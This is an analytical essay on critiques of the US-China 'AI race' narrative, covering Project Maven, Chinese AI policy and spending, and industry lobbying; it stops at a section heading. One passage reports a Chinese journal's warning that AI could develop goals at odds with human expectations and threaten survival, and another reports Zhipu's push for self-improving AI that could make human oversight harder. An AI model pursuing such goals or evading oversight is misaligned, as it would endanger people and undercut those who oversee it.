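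The paper's examples from AI policy are more recent but less international. The European Commission drew heavily on a group of 52 experts, all European, for its 2020 plans to regulate AI, which led to the AI Act that became law in 2024. The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 after 15 months of consultation, all within the United States. Because different regions' principles overlap, the authors infer that ideas had crossed borders. That is plausible, though experts facing similar problems may also reach similar conclusions on their own.

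### Google and Project Maven

The critics' most striking example of influence over a powerful company is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. Over 1,000 scholars and researchers supported them in an open letter. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

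Google also wrote AI principles in response to the outcry, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It promised not to pursue weapons or anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (DatacenterDynamics, *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*). It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

The protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's, which continued Maven with other contractors. Google had made its principles alone, so it could cancel them whenever it liked, and it dropped both promises in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Google was using the race narrative to justify abandoning limits that the Cambridge critics had held up as a success.

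In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the contracts by suing the government, and Biddle (2026) describes the documents in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", intelligence and logistics.

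Google went further in April 2026, when it amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work. More than 560 employees published a protest hours before news of the deal broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, but this time the company went ahead. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

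In the contract, the parties reportedly agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, so in practice the Pentagon decides what oversight is "appropriate". The same difficulty with interpretation arises here between an American company and its own government, and two rival states would have even less reason to trust each other's reading.

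Refusing had also become risky. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a later announcement by the War Department (the Defense Department's new name), lists eight companies, including Google but not Anthropic.

Some employees still object. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, an engineer who joined Google's AI laboratory in 2023 to work on electricity grids and resigned in October 2026. She told her colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents was a terrible idea. Her resignation shows that individual researchers can still refuse, as Belfield advised, but it did not end the Pentagon contract.

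Maven was never a very good test of cooperation between China and the West. Scholars from Japan, China and Korea were among those who supported the employees, but only the employees had leverage, because the American company they worked for needed their labour. The paper was written in 2020, when the result still looked secure. Later events suggest that activism can win a concession from a company, but that the concession may not last once the company's competitors and government push the other way.

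### What became of the recommendations

The authors recommended joint research, more translation, conferences on different continents, and exchanges for young researchers. They thought academics were well placed to start, because two scholars can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. This probably holds better in private than in published work, since a Chinese scholar who publicly criticises Beijing takes a much greater risk than an American who criticises Washington.

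They suggested joint research comparing what people in different cultures hope for and fear from AI. They expected people to agree most easily on which outcomes to avoid, because every culture values safety, but did not want researchers to neglect shared hopes. They also proposed common arrangements for sharing research and data on AI safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Yi Zeng continued the discussion in a series of workshops, which CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes as a continuation of the 2020 paper. The third workshop, which they chaired on December 9, 2022, had a wider range of speakers than the 2019 meeting in Cambridge. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* lists participants from countries including Brazil, Malaysia, New Zealand,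 Russia, South Africa and the United States. Participants discussed which uses of AI were risky enough to need special attention and how to build an inclusive global network.

The organisers put recordings of the 2021 and 2022 talks online, so the workshops helped people hear one another. But while speakers from so many countries can usefully compare principles on a panel, it is a poor place to work out a detailed rule between Beijing and Washington.

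American and Chinese researchers already worked together extensively. Gabbott cites Stanford University's 2022 AI Index, which found that they wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. The number of joint papers had fallen as political tension grew.

Translation has gone better. The authors published their paper in Chinese, and specialists at American universities have continued to translate Chinese policy documents. Anyone can now use AI to get a readable translation of a Chinese plan in seconds, which has removed much of the remaining barrier. Readers who rely on AI translations may still miss an ambiguity like the one in China's 2030 goal.

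The recommendation on conferences had mixed results. The authors welcomed plans to hold two leading machine-learning conferences in Ethiopia in 2020 and South Korea in 2021, but the pandemic moved both online. ICLR, the one planned for Ethiopia, met in Rwanda in 2023. The authors also regretted that the conference on AI, Ethics and Society had always met in the United States. It met in Oxford in 2022. In 2025 NeurIPS, another leading conference, added a second site in Mexico City, partly because many researchers had trouble getting American visas.

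Events went most clearly against the authors' recommendations on visas. They knew of hardly any exchange programmes devoted to AI ethics and governance, and wanted governments to make it simpler and faster for experts to travel. Two weeks after their paper appeared in May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's efforts to put civilian technology to military use. In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, although Trump said within weeks that the students were welcome. China, by contrast, introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that October.

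Academics could carry out the recommendations on translation and workshops themselves, and largely did. But exchanges depended on governments, which were becoming more suspicious of the people the authors wanted to bring together.

### The limits the authors admit

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that much more powerful AI could create problems their approach does not solve. If someone built a superintelligent system, its makers would have to decide which values it should follow. They write that this would make it far more urgent to agree on shared values and to find ways to design systems that respect values people do not share. Countries that had agreed only on practical rules would then face the questions they had put off. In 2020 most experts expected such advances to be decades away, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues warned that the necessary agreements might take decades too.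 Many forecasters now expect the advances much sooner.

Their largest reservation is about power and politics. They say it is unclear how much international collaborations can influence the United States, China and the giant companies based there. Even if a broad group agreed on an ethical framework, it would be hard to make the most powerful follow it. They did not examine many of the obstacles to enforcement, and they call for research on when attempts to change global norms have succeeded. Experts have sometimes influenced governments, as with ozone and arms control, but without that research it is unclear how often they fail.

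They also want a wider analysis of power that shows what academic initiatives can and cannot do. That analysis would have to explain why a government should accept a limit on AI that it expects would lose it a military advantage. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs once it expected to sell something else. The paper identifies nothing comparable that would make restraint acceptable to Beijing or Washington.

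## Is China racing the United States to AGI?

Washington is reluctant to accept limits on AI partly because it believes that China is sprinting to AGI and could take the lead if the United States paused. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not in such a sprint.

### The argument of "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

The essay is the third chapter of a book on AI edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he denies that China is trying to win this one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that there is a race to AGI, but says it is mostly between American companies.

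*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage. Since he finds this plausible, his case depends on what China is doing, not on doubts about the technology.

The race narrative could be true even if it is mainly Americans who promote it. If Beijing had a secret AGI programme, Chinese officials would keep quiet, and Americans might be the only people talking about it. The claim about who promotes the narrative is also hard to check. The Georgetown researchers who searched for competitive language about AI looked only at articles in English, and a similar search of Chinese sources would be a fairer test.

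A government racing to AGI, in the sense that worries Washington, would want AGI, believe that reaching it first mattered enormously, and commit unusual resources to the effort. Official documents give some idea of what Chinese leaders want, but how they handle money and chips is better evidence of how much they want it.

### Official aims

The State Council issued the AI+ Initiative in August 2025. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and resembles the 2015 Internet+ plan, which aimed to spread an existing technology through the economy. The initiative's main numerical targets are for how widely AI is used. The target for smart devices and AI agents is over 70% in 2027 and over 90% in 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, overstates the 2030 target by describing it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy.

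Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees little new in this. He told Transformer that the Communist Party has long looked about five years ahead and asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals, and that it viewed AI in the same practical way six years earlier.

The timing of AI+ also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, pointed out that Zhipu and DeepSeek had released models in 2024 that matched leading Western ones. Beijing then promoted adoption, whereas a government that wanted AGI above all might have poured money into the two companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They also reported that most of China's influential policy advisers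 doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, gives AI much more attention than its predecessor. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and notes a full chapter on computing power. The plan also commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed itself to any particular approach. China has set a percentage target and a deadline for the adoption of smart devices, but not for general AI.

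China's published plans are good evidence that Beijing has not mobilised the country for AGI. They also serve as instructions to ministries, provinces and state-owned banks, and officials who want thousands of people to work towards a goal usually have to tell them what it is. The plans are weaker evidence about what a small secret programme might be doing, since governments don't always publish their aims. Nobody could have learned of the Manhattan Project from Roosevelt's public budgets.

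### What the Chinese term means

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". 通用 (*tōngyòng*) is an ordinary word for things with many uses. To an English speaker in the field, "AGI" suggests a machine that equals a human mind, but the Chinese term could just as well describe a versatile tool. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies in this sense.

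This ambiguity does not clearly favour either side. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. An American who read this translated as "AGI" might have concluded that China's leaders had joined the race, but the Politburo may only have meant chatbots that can do many things. Still, Chinese officials may sometimes mean AGI when they use the term.

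Part of the Chinese state has supported AGI research for years. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun, has had government backing since 2020. Zhu doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world.

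If they are right, China's heavy investment in robots could bring it closer to AGI, even though officials describe the investment as industrial policy. Analysts who look only for huge data centres might miss this route. That possibility is a reason for caution about the critics' claim, but it does not show that Beijing is in a hurry. Zhu's approach is one of several that Chinese scientists are pursuing, and the government has not staked the country's future on it.

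### Xi Jinping and the "whole-nation system"

Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session on AI on April 25, 2025 are probably the best official evidence for the opposing view. He told the leadership to face up to China's gaps and redouble its efforts. He wanted breakthroughs in theory, advanced chips and basic software, so that China could gain an advantage. He also called for full use of the "new whole-nation system", according to state media. Chinese leaders use this phrase to mean concentrating the resources of government, companies and universities on a strategic technology. An earlier version produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite.

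That does sound like a country preparing for a contest, but in the same speech Xi asked for an emphasis on applications, and the official summary did not set AGI as a goal. China has to buy the technologies he singled out from abroad or do without them. The state has invested heavily in them. In May 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), several times the size of the AI fund it created the following January.

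A country needs chips for AGI, but also for factory robots, phones and missiles. The United States had cut off China's supply of the best chips, so China would want to make its own even if its leaders gave no thought to superintelligence. The speech is strong evidence that Xi sees AI as a field of national rivalry, but it doesn't show whether he thinks a country can win that rivalry by reaching AGI first.

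### Money, chips and electricity

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Asia Times reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course for about $650 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026. Alibaba, which it called China's most ambitious AI investor, had committed to spend an average of about $18 billion a year over three years. On average, each of the four American companies was spending about nine times as much as Alibaba.

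Counting AI spending across the whole of China narrows the gap but does not close it. Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach as much as 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year, less than a sixth of what the four American companies expected to spend in 2026. The analysts expected the Chinese government to supply more than half of that money, whereas private companies supply most of the money in the United States.

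Some of the larger Chinese figures warrant the same caution as the 2018 spending totals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a 1 trillion yuan government investment in AI and robotics as a sign of Beijing's growing interest. The state-owned Bank of China promised that sum in loans and other finance over five years, or about $28 billion a year for a whole industry and its suppliers.

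The gap in computing power is also wide. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's. China's advantage is in electricity, the supply of which limits the building of American data centres. VandeHei reports that BloombergNEF, a research company, expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. If Chinese chipmakers caught up, China could put their chips to use quickly.

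China's low spending can mean that it doesn't want to race or that it can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have less money and fewer advanced chips. A strategy of adoption suits China's strengths, such as its strong manufacturing base and plentiful industrial data. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens the critics' case a little, because if scarcity is keeping China from racing, China might start once chips became plentiful.

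A follower can also get good results for less money by learning from the leader's published research and training its own models on the output of the leader's models. The Trump administration has accused China of reverse engineering American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. Spending therefore understates how close Chinese companies can stay to American labs, though overtaking one this way would be hard.

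### Has the state taken control of computing power?

How Beijing has used its scarce chips is better evidence of whether China is racing to AGI than how many it has. Training the largest models can take tens of thousands of advanced chips working together for months. If Chinese firms hold a tenth of the world's AI computing power, split among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and many smaller companies, none of them can easily match a leading American lab. A government determined to win would have a strong reason to put most of the chips in one place and let its best researchers use them.

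According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which would be necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI on the American model. The government does want to link data centres into a national network, but mainly so that customers can find spare capacity. Such a network might make it easier to requisition computing power in a crisis, but linking data centres is very different from giving their chips to a single project.

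Chinese AI development is also less centralised than Americans often imagine. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said there was some interest in AGI in China, but that it drove neither Party policy nor the decisions of the many entrepreneurs and local governments building the industry. The account omits the expert's name and position, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

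In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American limits, after the Trump administration had allowed its sale to China. The host of a podcast episode with Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, asked why a country in an all-out race would not buy every chip it could get (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*).

Chinese AI companies wanted the H20, but their government made it harder for them to get it. A government preparing for a long contest might do this to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers. But Beijing put independence and security ahead of the speed of its own laboratories, which is difficult to reconcile with a belief that AGI is two or three years away and that the winner takes everything. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that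 it later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy in Chinese AI development that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and their researchers publish their methods in English. It would be odd to give away a technology that one expected to determine which country dominated the world. However, a company that is behind has good commercial reasons for openness, because free models attract users and it has fewer secrets to lose. There are also signs that Chinese authorities have become more cautious. Early in 2025, they reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that the travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained.

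None of this rules out a secret programme. But one large enough to compete with American labs would need a great many chips, and in China those would have to come from companies that would almost certainly notice they were missing.

### Chinese companies that want AGI

The critics' case is weaker for companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that limits on chips held the company back more than a lack of money did. In early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. That September he described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

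By late 2026, some Chinese developers were also talking openly about the feedback loop on which the strong race narrative depends. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called this loop, recursive self-improvement, a critical path to AGI and warned that it could make human oversight harder. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improvement as "a very plain idea". In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a five-level scheme for self-improving AI, summarised in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

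Only about a year earlier, Tse had described Chinese developers as more interested in useful products than in AGI timelines and intelligence explosions. He may have been right then, but the change suggests that a description of a whole country's attitude to AI can quickly go out of date.

Announcing a goal of AGI costs less than building data centres, and executives everywhere use grand goals to attract staff and investors. Transformer puts the total Zhipu had raised, including from its stock market listing, at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Executives also don't all mean the same thing by AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an obvious exception.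 The difference matters because lasting world dominance would probably require superintelligence.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He does not find that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. His comment supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the strong narrative is mainly a Western one, but it is a specialist's impression and came before much of the recent Chinese talk of self-improvement.

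VandeHei reports a consensus among experts that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, at a fraction of the investment, though nobody can measure the gap precisely. In September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, came from Chinese companies. Popularity there depends heavily on price, so the ranking shows that Chinese models are good and cheap, but not necessarily the best.

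Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race to AGI was between "predominantly US-headquartered companies", which allowed for a few Chinese ones. His argument now depends on that allowance, because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba want to build AGI and are close enough behind to compete. It would be fairer to describe a race among companies in two countries, in which the American ones have a lead and far more money.

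How much comfort Americans should take from a lead of half a year depends on the technology. If AI spreads as electricity did, six months hardly matters. If self-improvement makes progress explosive, it could matter a great deal, although a follower that close might begin its own explosion before the leader could do much with its advantage. The technology analyst Dan Wang doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage and thinks Chinese companies are well placed to stay close behind, according to the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

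### Chinese officials and the "intelligence explosion"

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

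The article makes some recent generalisations about China look too confident. In September VandeHei wrote that Chinese leaders were not alarmed by the idea of rogue AI ending humanity, and worried mostly about AI turning people against the regime. He cited as evidence a public warning by the spy chief, Chen Yixin, about threats to political and ideological security. But officials can fear both dissent and rogue AI, and that same month The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

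Many educated Chinese are not convinced that AI will transform everything. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded in a Chinese policy journal that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems. He argued that companies had spent enormous sums but productivity had hardly risen outside the technology sector. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he also cited Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know how to do many things they cannot put into words. He thinks this limits current AI to work that people can describe in explicit steps.

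The *Qiushi* article does not show that China is racing, because an official who expects AI to threaten human survival has a reason to hold back. But it affects Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Rendall and colleagues cite his chapter when they say policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If Chinese leaders stop dismissing it, they will lose one reason to stay out of a race. They might conclude that nobody should build it, or that China must not let the United States build it first.

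Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks it is dangerous for leaders to disagree about what is at stake. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if officials had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were. By that reasoning, Chinese belief in an intelligence explosion could help as well as harm, because two governments that fear the same event have something to negotiate about.

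### Competing without racing to AGI

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, rejects the idea that China is racing to AGI. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were pursuing AI at every level, from chips and data centres to models and applications, but that AGI was not their goal. As the title of his March commentary for Brookings, *China is running multiple AI races*, suggests, he sees Chinese developers competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because chips are scarce and partly because Beijing wants them to.

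China is doing well in several of these contests. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, and the Chinese company DJI has over 70% of the global commercial drone market. Xi has also set out a plan to make China the leading provider of AI to the world. He spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took his presence as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technological priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

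VandeHei goes further and claims that both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and dominate the coming decades economically and militarily. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would accept much of the race narrative. But he names no Chinese official who has said this, and the rest of his article describes a government preoccupied with adoption and control. The 2017 plan's reference to "commanding heights" gives his claim only limited support.

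If "race" means a struggle for economic and military advantage, Ferguson is therefore right that two superpowers are competing over AI with few restraints. The critics mostly don't deny this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition and rivalry inevitable for now. People who hear only the word "fiction" may think the critics' message is much more comforting than it is.

The evidence supports a limited version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the Chinese government has a crash programme to reach AGI before the United States. Its plans, its choice of targets and its treatment of foreign chips all suggest that it does not. Its treatment of chips is the most persuasive evidence because it disadvantaged Chinese companies. But none of this shows that China is not competing, and Chinese companies have become more serious contenders for AGI than the chapter's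 title suggests.

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on a discussion forum, also criticises the sceptics, treating their failure to foresee Chinese progress as a lesson in bad reasoning. One writer it criticised replied that the original dispute had been about evidence. In 2024, the US-China commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI had published a 793-page report, and one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The writer found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The writer argued that the commission had offered no proof that China was racing, but did not claim to know that it wasn't.

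Both sides of that exchange have a point. Many Western observers underestimated how good Chinese models would become, but their mistake about ability does not show that the Chinese government had the intention Helberg attributed to it. Still, a government that already has strong companies can act on a new intention faster than one that has to build an industry first, so the rise of DeepSeek and its rivals gives Americans less time to notice a change.

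### Signs of a change

The clearest sign that China was racing to AGI would be a decision to pool computing power, for example if Beijing ordered Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hand over chips to one laboratory. A rush to buy every available foreign chip, after China refused the H20, would suggest that speed had become more important than independence. An official plan with a target date for AGI would be another sign. Another, which Belfield recommends watching for, would be leading researchers suddenly going quiet after publishing regularly.

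Other developments would be harder to interpret. A Chinese company might stop releasing its models because the state had told it to, or because it had decided to charge for them. More spending on data centres could support wider use of AI as easily as an attempt to build AGI, since millions of people using AI agents need a lot of computing power. More talk of superintelligence in Party journals could come before either a race or an agreement to avoid one.

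Analysts should probably not wait for a formal announcement. The current Five-Year Plan runs until 2030, and many forecasters expect AGI around then or soon after. If Chinese leaders changed their minds, the movement of chips and researchers would probably show it well before the next plan did.

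## Who promotes the race story, and who gains?

Many people in Washington believe the Chinese government has a crash programme to reach AGI. If it has none, the belief needs another explanation. In his chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Americans and their associates in general terms. "When the chips are down" names the companies, investors and foundations that spread the story and describes what they wanted from it.

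### The 2026 paper

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim dated their preprint April 28, 2026. One co-author has announced that the open-access journal Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs accepted it. In the subtitle, they call technology companies and their backers "power brokers".

Liu writes in Transformer that the technology industry has used the race narrative to advance a broad agenda that includes export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The evidence comes mostly from public records of testimony to Congress, submissions to the White House, advertisements, contracts, donations and officials' previous jobs. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything could get it done.

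A record like this can show what people said, what they wanted and what they later received, but it is much weaker evidence that their words produced the result. Liu's article is mainly about successes. Establishing cause would also require looking at companies that lobbied without mentioning China and companies that mentioned China and lost.

### A Senate hearing and the Pentagon

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), made an early version of the argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. Two years earlier, when Facebook still hoped to return to the Chinese market, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square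 for the cameras. In August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote.

Congress passed no general privacy law after the hearing, but it had passed none in the years before either, so Zuckerberg's warning may have made little difference.

Companies that sell to the armed forces had a more direct use for the story. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That figure is hard to reconcile with company spending in the two countries, though he may have meant only government or military spending. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration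 in 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that America must win "the AI War".

According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the Pentagon had its own concerns about China. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, urged technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions. The US and China also compete most plainly in military AI, so some of this spending would make sense even to someone who rejected the rest of the race narrative.

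The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, brought together buyers and sellers of AI. Its members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2021 it recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, more federal money for research, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some commissioners' employers could expect to win some of the resulting contracts. These commissioners also understood AI far better than most officials, which is why Congress wanted their advice.

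The example that looks most like salesmanship comes from OpenAI. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is only one official's judgement, but the claim was specific enough to check, unlike most of the other examples, which are general warnings.

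### State laws and elections

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. No American law had required this before. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives.

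The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. The industry was also split, since Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had supported the bill. The campaign against the bill had used the argument about China, but there is little sign that this argument decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

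In its March 2025 response to the White House's request for advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, by Transformer's count. The race argument fits some of these proposals better than others. Data centres plausibly affect which country leads in AI. Looser copyright rules for training data might too, if Chinese developers ignore copyright, but they would save OpenAI money at the expense of writers and publishers even if China had no AI industry.

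The argument has also failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters warned the US would lose the AI race to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Evidently, many senators who wanted to be tough on China did not think this required them to stop their states from regulating AI.

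Companies then took the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China, and its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs for state politics. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

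Race talk can also make opponents look disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, Kelly claimed that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". A legislator who wants a safety rule for purely domestic reasons then has to defend his patriotism before he can discuss the rule.

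### One story, two chip policies

The race was an argument for restricting chip sales to China under Biden and for allowing some under Trump. The decision to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips angered Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

Liu traces the Biden approach to Schmidt, Anthropic, the RAND research institute and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where several of the officials behind Biden's controls had worked. Under Trump, the most influential people came from another part of the industry. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI, the main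 reason for Biden's controls, "a distraction".

The companies' accounts of the race closely match their businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants to keep the best chips away from those developers.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for why researchers promote the race story. CSET and RAND did not sell chips or AI models. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. But people who study catastrophe, like the Cambridge critics, have an obvious reason of their own to worry about who builds AGI.

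The race could still be real even though officials have used it to justify opposite policies, because people can agree on a problem and choose opposite responses. But an official who hears about the race from a company should consider what the company sells, since that may give it a reason to promote the story.

### The postponed executive order

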